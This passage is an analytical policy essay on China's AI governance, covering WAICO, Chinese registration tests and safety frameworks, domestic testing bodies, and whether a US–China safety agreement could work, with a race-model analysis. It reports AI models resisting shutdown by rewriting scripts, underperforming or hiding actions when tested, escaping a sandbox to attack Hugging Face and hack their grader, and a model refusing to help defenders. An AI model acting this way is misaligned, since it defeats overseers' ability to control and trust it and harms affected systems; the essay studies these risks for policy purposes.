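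Neither China's two earlier texts nor the official accounts of WAICO contain specific obligations like those China declined in Seoul, so its refusals cannot be explained entirely by a dislike of texts written by American allies. But none of the three binds a rival of China, so they do not show which obligations China would accept alongside the United States.

### Help for countries left out of other forums

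China presents WAICO as a service to developing countries. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it before the signing as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, criticized global AI governance as fragmented and badly under-representing developing countries.

The complaint is fair, since Kenya was the only African founder of the testing network, while WAICO has 13 African members. For most of those members, the immediate difficulty is getting AI and finding people who can run it, and the frontier safety summits did little to help with either.

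In 2024 China also introduced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan to help developing countries with infrastructure and technical skills, and it formed a group at the UN with Zambia to promote the same work. At the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

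Xi called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and a way to respond to the Global South, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also promised to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable by improving laws, standards and ethical guidelines. China Economic Review reports this as a commitment by China, so it does not bind the other members.

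The training offer of 1,000 places a year is small for such an ambitious programme. If only WAICO's 37 other founding members shared the places, each would receive about 27. That could make a real difference to a small regulator with a handful of technical staff, but it would not give Ethiopia or Pakistan an AI industry. The pledge came from China, so WAICO will need its own budget if members are to depend on it for more than Chinese aid.

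*China's WAICO Initiative*, published by the Ankara research centre ANKASAM, predicts that the organisation will focus on the Global South but suggests it could become less one-sided as membership grows. Projects that China neither paid for nor supplied would be a better sign of this than the number of members.

Members of the organization have not had to choose between access to AI and safety. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa, both founding members, also signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing of frontier models. They evidently want training through the organization as well as limits set elsewhere.

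### A supplement to the United Nations

Supporting the UN is WAICO's third priority, and Guterres welcomed the organisation. In Shanghai he called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua. He argued that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a say.

His attendance lent WAICO some legitimacy, but no UN body created or oversees it. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese business publication Caixin, described the project as an attempt to shape global governance "outside the United Nations system". In 2023 China favoured discussing an international institution within the UN framework, but it then set up WAICO as a separate organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. The 38 founding members are about a fifth of the UN's membership.

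WAICO can still be useful to the UN as a separate body. It could run training courses or match health ministries with software suppliers, which the General Assembly rarely does, without duplicating the UN's scientific panel or governance dialogue. But it does not provide the common safety baselines and independent oversight that Guterres asked for in November. 孙 and 周 report that members will explore cooperation with the UN. The Council could start by giving UN agencies observer seats and publishing its work for non-members to use.

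Xinhua's claim that WAICO is the first intergovernmental organisation of its kind also needs qualifying. SESEC calls it a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which has brought governments together since 2020 and now works with the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Compared with the partnership, WAICO is new in having a founding treaty and mostly developing-country members.

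### A channel for Chinese standards and influence

India's World argues that China is building institutions to shape the rules for AI. As the host country, China has an advantage because its AI industry is by far the strongest of any member's and it will probably pay for much of the early work. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether members will have a real choice or will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards.

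This seems most likely to happen under the second priority. If WAICO matches a ministry that needs an AI system with a supplier, Chinese companies will be better placed to provide it than those of any other member. The ministry's engineers then learn that system, and later purchases have to work with it. A Chinese standard can take hold this way without anyone voting for it. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, similarly argues that norms may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

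The worry also extends to political values. Ludovika found that the statements about WAICO barely mentioned human rights, apart from references to safe use. By contrast, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is mainly about human rights. Ludovika also connects Serbia's membership with heavy Chinese investment there. The connection is suggestive, but a country with strong trade ties to China has ordinary reasons to join, and the investment does not show that anyone made membership a condition.

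There are good replies to the stronger versions of this charge. No official account gives WAICO the power to impose a standard, and members remain free to buy from American or European companies. The action plan backed the established standards bodies. CEIAS itself notes that Chinese open models are already spreading abroad, so China does not need WAICO to export them. How much influence WAICO adds will depend on who leads the Secretariat, who pays for it and how the Council votes.

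Chinese influence could improve safety if it came with better testing. CEIAS cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. It suggests that WAICO could encourage stricter tests of Chinese and other models. Members that use those models have a direct interest in the results and could ask the Council for a working group to run the tests.

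## AI safety rules and testing inside China

China already requires companies to test an AI service before they offer it to the public. This requirement is similar in form to what 22 political leaders called for in September 2026, but the Chinese test is mainly for unlawful content. Its pass marks do not cover the dangers an international agreement would aim to prevent, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen or that evades its operators.

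### Registration before launch

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider has to register if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) interprets this condition broadly enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

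Registration has four steps:

1. The developer checks its training data and its model against a TC260 standard and writes a safety assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, with its terms of service, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the file, try out the model themselves and pass the application to the CAC in Beijing.
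4. If the CAC approves, it adds the service to a public list and the company can launch.

The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. An app that only connects to a registered model can use a shorter procedure. A company that builds on someone else's model must choose a registered one, a rule that matters most for foreign developers.

After a service launches, officials can still inspect its provider, which must then explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. They can also suspend a service that breaks the rules. Chinese developers therefore already face specific duties and outside checks, though only their own government does the checking.

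The measures exempt companies, universities and laboratories that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer could therefore build a model capable of serious cyberattacks and use it internally without registering. Such a model can do harm before it has any customers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports on the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, recounts how OpenAI's GPT-6.0 escaped that month from its sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely, and attacked the download site Hugging Face. It is also unclear how rules written for services apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights.

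### What the registration test measures

TC260 set out the tests in February 2024, and a national standard along the same lines took effect in November 2025. These are the main pass marks in the 2024 document:

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
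| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Model refuses no more than 5% |

The last check stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every question. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so the model has to give acceptable answers on them.

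An item is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct and seven concern people's rights, such as privacy. The last two concern unreliable answers in sensitive settings such as medicine.

Political content makes up a large part of the test. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each of the eight "core socialist values" risks. Those 400 questions are a fifth of the smallest bank allowed. For questions a model should refuse, the equivalent minimum share is about a third. Both figures slightly overstate the political share because the eight risks also include violence and pornography, but a developer can add more political questions.

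The document mentions catastrophic dangers that providers should watch for: models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and people who use models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it includes no test questions or pass mark for any of these dangers.

The existing pass mark would be too low for these dangers anyway. The CAC may tolerate a chatbot that gives an unacceptable answer to one question in ten, but a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen that often would be a serious threat.

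Regulators' more recent work has similar priorities. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes that year's tougher enforcement to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. The authorities have also begun building a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) among the concerns behind it.

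### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 pays much more attention to catastrophic risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. Version 1.0 sorted risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Version 2.0 added a third class for wider effects on society, such as job losses, and version 3.0 keeps all three.

The framework's biggest change is in its treatment of loss of control. Version 1.0 presented this as a distant possibility that AI might become self-aware and compete with humans for power. Concordia AI still judged, in *AI Safety in China #17*, that Version 1.0 addressed frontier risks substantially. Version 2.0 added practical measures, including kill switches and a way to return a model to an earlier version, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle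 Emerging AI Risks*.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes loss of control as something that has begun to happen. It cites industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

- Some models kept working after an order to stop, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some performed worse on purpose, or hid what they had done, once they detected a test.
- Some broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded into real systems outside.

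The third item probably refers to GPT-6.0's attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. The preface to version 3.0 also says that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and it raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The principles call for research into common rules on catastrophic risks and include threats to human survival among the dangers that require prompt action.

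Versions 1.0 and 2.0 both warned that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and version 1.0 advised developers to screen such material out of their training data. Official attention to this risk has been uneven. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* pointed out that China's arms control white paper of late 2025 discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but no other AI-assisted route to weapons of mass destruction. By 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 came out, the newsletter had reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from combining AI with biology.

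The framework has also become more specific about open-weight models. Version 1.0 warned mainly that flaws in a base model would pass into the products built on it. Version 2.0 added that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. But the only remedy it proposed was to assess more carefully how flaws spread, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this unsatisfying.

Version 3.0 identifies the two central problems with open models: people can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot update every copy. It also criticises closed models, because the developer alone designs the safeguards and outsiders have difficulty auditing them. According to a state television interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), it sets out what people who download and use open models must not do. The CAC cannot punish users abroad, so these prohibitions have little force against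 them.

Version 3.0 of the framework still covers *anquan* in the broad sense of both safety and security. Its list of risks includes "individual countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. American officials would regard that as a trade dispute, so if the two governments used the framework as their agenda for safety talks, they would soon be arguing about chips.

#### Legal force

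The framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in the television interview that it is a guide, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Companies have good reason to take it seriously because the CAC guided the drafting, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the CAC's data and technology centre among the bodies that drafted it.

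A test without a passing threshold leaves much to the discretion of the official applying it. A developer whose model resisted shutdown would not automatically lose its registration or pay a fine unless a binding rule or a standard enforced by the CAC required it. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes as a sign of continued policy attention. The clause supports risk monitoring and safety supervision in general terms but sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

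### Who tests for dangerous capabilities

Chinese researchers already run many of the tests that the registration procedure leaves out. China has no central institute like Britain's AI Security Institute, and the China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing organisations.

Triolo, who attended the World AI Conference in 2025 and 2026, thinks these organisations divide the work. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds much of the testing infrastructure, while institutes in Beijing, including one at Tsinghua University, work on which risks to test for and why. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that WAICO would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety. So far, WAICO is starting with training and technology for developing countries, while the association and its partners took part in technical workshops and international discussions at the 2026 conference.

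#### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which receives government support, developed a framework with Concordia AI for deciding when a model has become too dangerous. It covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between models.

Each risk has two thresholds. A model below the "yellow line" is in the green zone, where routine deployment and monitoring are enough. If a model crosses the yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If the model crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

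The laboratory published its first results in July 2025. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation because they were good at changing people's opinions. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

These results are now out of date, particularly on cyberattacks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has since produced working attacks on the Firefox browser. In February 2026 the laboratory updated its tests to include harder cyberattack scenarios and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that expand their own memory and tools.

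The red lines resemble the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul in 2024, but the laboratory cannot enforce them. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand a company's unreleased model or that its test results affect registration. It also trains its own models, so it would be judging competitors. It can test open-weight models without permission, but only after their developers publish them.

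#### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI does not develop frontier models, so it avoids this conflict of interest. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform started in late 2025 with models from 15 developers, including the leading Chinese and American ones. The platform covers the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each risk, Concordia measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then combines the results into a Risk Index that rises with capability and falls as safeguards improve.

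The first results were worrying. Over one year, the highest risk index of any model rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemical risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. A single model can raise the maximum, so these figures do not describe the typical model. Indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low. For cyberattacks, the indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell.

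In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July. In the next update, in August, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in the tests could explain some of that rise, since the earlier increases were far smaller.

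The index probably understates the danger from open-weight models. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing. A Chinese open model and an American closed one with the same score are therefore not equally safe.

### Company promises and practice

Chinese developers have made promises similar to those of their Western competitors. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, gathered safety commitments from 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The companies promised to:

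- set up teams responsible for safety
- test models before release, including by "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses)
- protect their data
- secure their infrastructure
- be more open about their models
- invest in research on frontier safety.

An outsider could check some of these commitments, such as whether a company has a safety team. But they are less demanding than the ones Zhipu had accepted in Seoul seven months earlier, because they do not require a company to name a level of risk at which it would stop. A company could therefore find a dangerous capability in a model and release it anyway without breaking the commitments.

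Some firms have since gone further. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in autumn 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

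Filtering the training data suits an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse. Users can easily remove refusals, but to add knowledge the model never had, they have to find suitable data and train it further. After filtering, Kimi still kept most of its ability to find faults in software, probably because a model that writes good software can also do this. Filtering lowered Kimi's score by 9.5 points, but the model whose weights Moonshot published still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor.

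Removing hacking skills from a model also makes it less useful to defenders. After GPT-6.0 attacked Hugging Face, an American proprietary model refused to help with the defence, and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 helped instead. Moonshot could reasonably have kept the material for that reason. Registration sets no threshold for hacking ability, so the company's decision to remove the material is evidence that at least one Chinese laboratory does more for safety than the rules require.

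### How far official concern has moved

There is good evidence that Chinese officials now take catastrophic risk more seriously. Besides version 3.0 of the framework, the most striking example is *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November 2026 by *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

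Xi also spoke about safety at the World AI Conference. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that the remarks "could have been written by me". Concordia AI, which published its 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China in July 2026, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. But EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that universities house most of the research groups, so the count reflects the work of academics more than that of regulators or companies.

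Other observers at the same conference were less impressed. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Graylin found that frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance matter and rarely made the risk of losing control of AI systems a priority. Several people argued that American chip restrictions made this worse by leaving less computing power for tests. They have an obvious interest in making that argument, but a laboratory short of chips may well cut testing first.

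Official statements also support the more sceptical view. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI in late 2025 but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down frontier development as "fearmongering", as Lee (2026) describes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

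The foreign ministry's remark is weak evidence. The ministry was responding to a proposal from the heads of American companies that lead the field, and a government that is behind can fear AI and still refuse to slow down. The think tank's ranking also predates the incidents described in version 3.0. Graylin's account is harder to dismiss because it matches the registration test, which sets detailed pass marks for political content but none for catastrophic risk.

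The sceptics are therefore right about what Chinese law required of developers in early December 2026. But the official view of the danger has changed, and in China such changes can quickly lead to new rules. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force about a year after the first framework appeared. Graylin advised foreign governments to propose joint work against criminals who misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons, arguing that proposals about loss of control would gain little support in Beijing. That advice may already be too cautious, because two months later TC260 published a framework that describes models resisting shutdown.

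## Whether an AI safety agreement could work without China

The case for including China does not depend on trusting its government. It rests on three premises:

1. Some AI harms cross borders, wherever the developer built the model.
2. A developer outside the agreement can soon reach the same capability as the developers inside it.
3. Governments inside the agreement will not accept limits that hand an outsider the lead.

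If all three premises hold, an agreement without China fails, because either its members refuse to sign strict limits or they sign and a Chinese developer builds the dangerous system anyway. But how far the premises hold depends on what the agreement requires. Publishing test results is a small burden for a developer, while going a year without training could make it lose its position in the market.

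### Harms that cross borders

The clearest warning so far came from an American laboratory, OpenAI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how, when OpenAI's GPT-6.0 attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software grading them. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a worry rather than a calculation, and the July incident hurt nobody. But national borders would not stop a botnet or an engineered pathogen.

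One objection is that harm depends on the victim's defences as well as on the attacker's model. Faster software updates and checks on orders for synthetic DNA help protect a country whichever foreign model an attacker uses, and they also work against criminals who would ignore a treaty. However, defenders need time, and GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox after a fix existed but before it reached users.

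Many other harms, such as discrimination by a hiring tool or bad medical advice from a chatbot, occur mostly in the countries where a company sells its product, and ordinary national law can deal with them. The case for including China is therefore limited to a few dangers, mainly cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Even for these, an agreement among American companies alone would have covered the developer whose model attacked Hugging Face.

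### How soon an outsider could catch up

According to China Books Review's *Before parity*, Amodei thought Chinese and open-source developers could take 6 to 12 months to match Mythos, which Anthropic first offered only to selected institutions. The present gap between models on sale is shorter, at about three months.

Chinese developers seem to have done at least that well on general ability. The Decoder describes Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as the first public model in the Mythos class. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with a later Fable model, though the lag in cybersecurity was longer.

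The main reason to doubt that China can keep up is its shortage of computing power, which Feith (2026) raised in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. The shortage could matter more as AI takes over AI research, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer automated researchers.

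Kimi K2 Thinking beat Grok 3 with far less training compute, but it came out nine months later, when methods had improved. Matching a level that someone else has already reached takes fewer resources than getting there first. Chinese developers have shown that they can follow quickly, but it is less clear how fast they would advance with nobody ahead of them.

### A twelve-month pause

Suppose the members of an agreement stop improving their models for 12 months, while an outsider that starts 6 months behind keeps progressing at the pace the members normally would. Without the pause, the members would have reached some dangerous capability in month 3.

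The outsider needs six months to reach the level at which the members stopped. The table shows what could happen next.

| Outsider's progress after month 6 | Outsider reaches the capability | Members reach it | Delay gained by the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, independently | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |
| Half speed, with nobody to copy | Month 12 | Month 15 | 9 months |
| None until the members resume | After the members | Month 15 | 12 months |

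If the outsider advances independently, it arrives first and is six months ahead when the pause ends. A longer pause would not help, because the delay can never exceed the outsider's original lag. Even a five-year pause would gain only six months, or three if the lag were three months. If the outsider depends entirely on copying, each month of the pause gains a month, and the members stay ahead.

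The value of the delay also depends on how people use it. Six months of safety research helps little if the outsider ignores the results and builds a model with less care.

Pausing only training would achieve much less than the table suggests. Anthropic has delayed one large training run by six weeks while its other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

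Several kinds of evidence would help to show how much China depends on copying:

- **Timing.** If Chinese models gain new abilities only after American models with those abilities go on sale, copying is the likelier explanation. A Chinese model that was first to an important capability would point the other way, since nobody can copy outputs that do not exist yet.
- **Loss of access.** If American companies cut off distillation or kept their best models private, a dependent developer would slow down within months.
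- **Training records.** These would show how much of a Chinese model's training data came from American models, but outsiders rarely see them.

This evidence is not yet decisive, and the role of distillation is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, but Chinese developers could still learn from other American models during that time.

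Both extremes in the table are unlikely. If the leading laboratories stopped, Chinese laboratories would keep making progress, because they do original work. But they would probably slow down, because they also learn from American papers, from open-weight models and from knowing that something can be done.

### Whether members would risk the lead

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, an American policy group. They wrote that each company "and country" faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

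The request names only the United States, but its reasoning applies most to China, because no other country is close enough to overtake American developers during a pause. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* concludes that any slowdown would have to be collective and that each participant would need a way to verify what the others were doing.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions what a lead in AI consists of and how much it is worth. A small advantage in models does not obviously outweigh factories, energy, minerals and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the American government would still control it.

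Theorists disagree about whether fear of disaster would restrain governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that the case for racing has severe problems even if a government cares only about its own country. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the winner gains so much that waiting looks worse. Much therefore depends on how governments weigh the risk of an accident against the risk of coming second.

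Americans have already accepted some limits that China has not matched. California passed a law on frontier AI safety in 2025, and Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company. Fear of losing the lead over China is a reason to reject only those limits that would delay American developers by more time than they are ahead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple game to study how competition affects safety when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

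A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is its Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds risk, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

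If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team. If that lead is *Δ*, the winning team's safety level is *Δ*/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. A team with a small lead knows that being careful could lose it the race.

The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability *μ* | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
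|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when competitors are less hostile to each other and when *μ* is higher, meaning that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. More surprisingly, it is always safest when competitors don't know how far along any of them are. This seems to make an agreement harder to justify, since governments would have to reveal something about their progress to check each other.

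But the result may not apply to an agreement. In the model, teams learn about each other's capability, and each chooses its safety level alone, with no agreed limit. Under an agreement, inspectors would report whether a rival was keeping to a limit, and knowing that it was would give a government a reason to do the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from the equilibrium, and warn that secrecy can damage the trust such an agreement needs.

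Each country already knows roughly where the other stands from public tests and open-weight releases, so ignorance is also no longer an option. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns of the table. Full openness is safer than partial secrecy in the second row, where enmity is lower, but more dangerous in the third.

Other assumptions fit the present race poorly. The model draws each team's capability independently, so no team can copy a rival. It also has a single winner and a single moment of danger, while real developers release one AI system after another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster harms all the competitors equally. The model still shows how a narrow lead and a hostile rival can push a developer to take risks it would otherwise avoid, but these assumptions mean that its percentages are not forecasts.

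### A treaty that includes both powers

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, favours an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down, with checks on whether either side is training forbidden models. Its *Early US policy priorities for AGI* calls this "Plan A". Lifland, who works there, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is far shorter. The pause example supports his argument, because if China can advance independently, an American pause gains no more time than China's lag.

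Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

The opening pause is the weakest part of this plan. The first US-Soviet agreement to limit strategic nuclear weapons took two and a half years to negotiate. With a lead of about three months, the United States could fall behind long before it learned whether China would sign. Making the pause conditional on early Chinese steps would reduce that risk but send a weaker signal.

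Distrust is a further obstacle. China Books Review argues that China's record of espionage, and of planting cyberweapons in foreign networks in advance, makes it hard to trust on AI safety. Arms control exists for rivals that do not trust each other, so this record is more a reason for strong verification than a reason against a treaty. A treaty with strong verification is the only proposal that could bring a slowdown lasting years, but it is also the hardest to obtain.

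### A coalition that bargains from a lead

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps that could overlap. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) described the last step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

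A coalition could start without China's consent, and a longer lead would give its members time to be careful. Anthropic argues in its paper on 2028 that a lead of 12 to 24 months would also help the United States engage China on safety. But the gap between US and Chinese models on sale is about three months, so the coalition would first have to make its lead several times longer. Amodei wants to do this by restricting chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills to do so, and that he thinks the United States is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

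China's reaction to the September essay shows the difficulty. The essay had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called it proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026), and the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

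The technology commentator Xiang Ligang, one of the Chinese critics Stan quotes, points out that Amodei says pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation but also wants to widen the American lead over China. State media would probably have criticised any such proposal from an American company, but Xiang's point does not depend on propaganda. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would gain by agreeing. The United States could offer to relax some chip controls in return for verified limits, but Amodei wants to keep the controls.

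In the race model, when the rivals know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between them. Export controls may lengthen the lead, but they probably also increase enmity, so they make the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a different approach. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expect that if a state sees a rival close to dominating the world through AI, it will sabotage the rival's project. The sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. They call the result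 "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

Deterrence requires no signed agreement and little trust. It also avoids a problem that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* raises, because it relies on each government fearing a deliberate attack on its own project rather than a shared accident.

But deterrence through threats of sabotage could easily fail. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a bid for AI dominance may look like ordinary commercial training. A government could mistake ordinary training for such a bid and start a war, or miss a real bid and fail to deter it. China also has so many developers that there may be no single project to sabotage. And the threat doesn't address accidents with less ambitious models, or open-weight models that people have already copied. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore pair deterrence with measures to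 keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

### Domestic rules regardless of China

A government can also regulate its own developers without waiting for other countries. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued for binding tests of AI models in June 2026. His November essay outlined American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), he would control that overall pace by letting an agency block models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards.

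None of the five needs China's agreement. Lifland criticises the essay for this because it seems to imply that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small.

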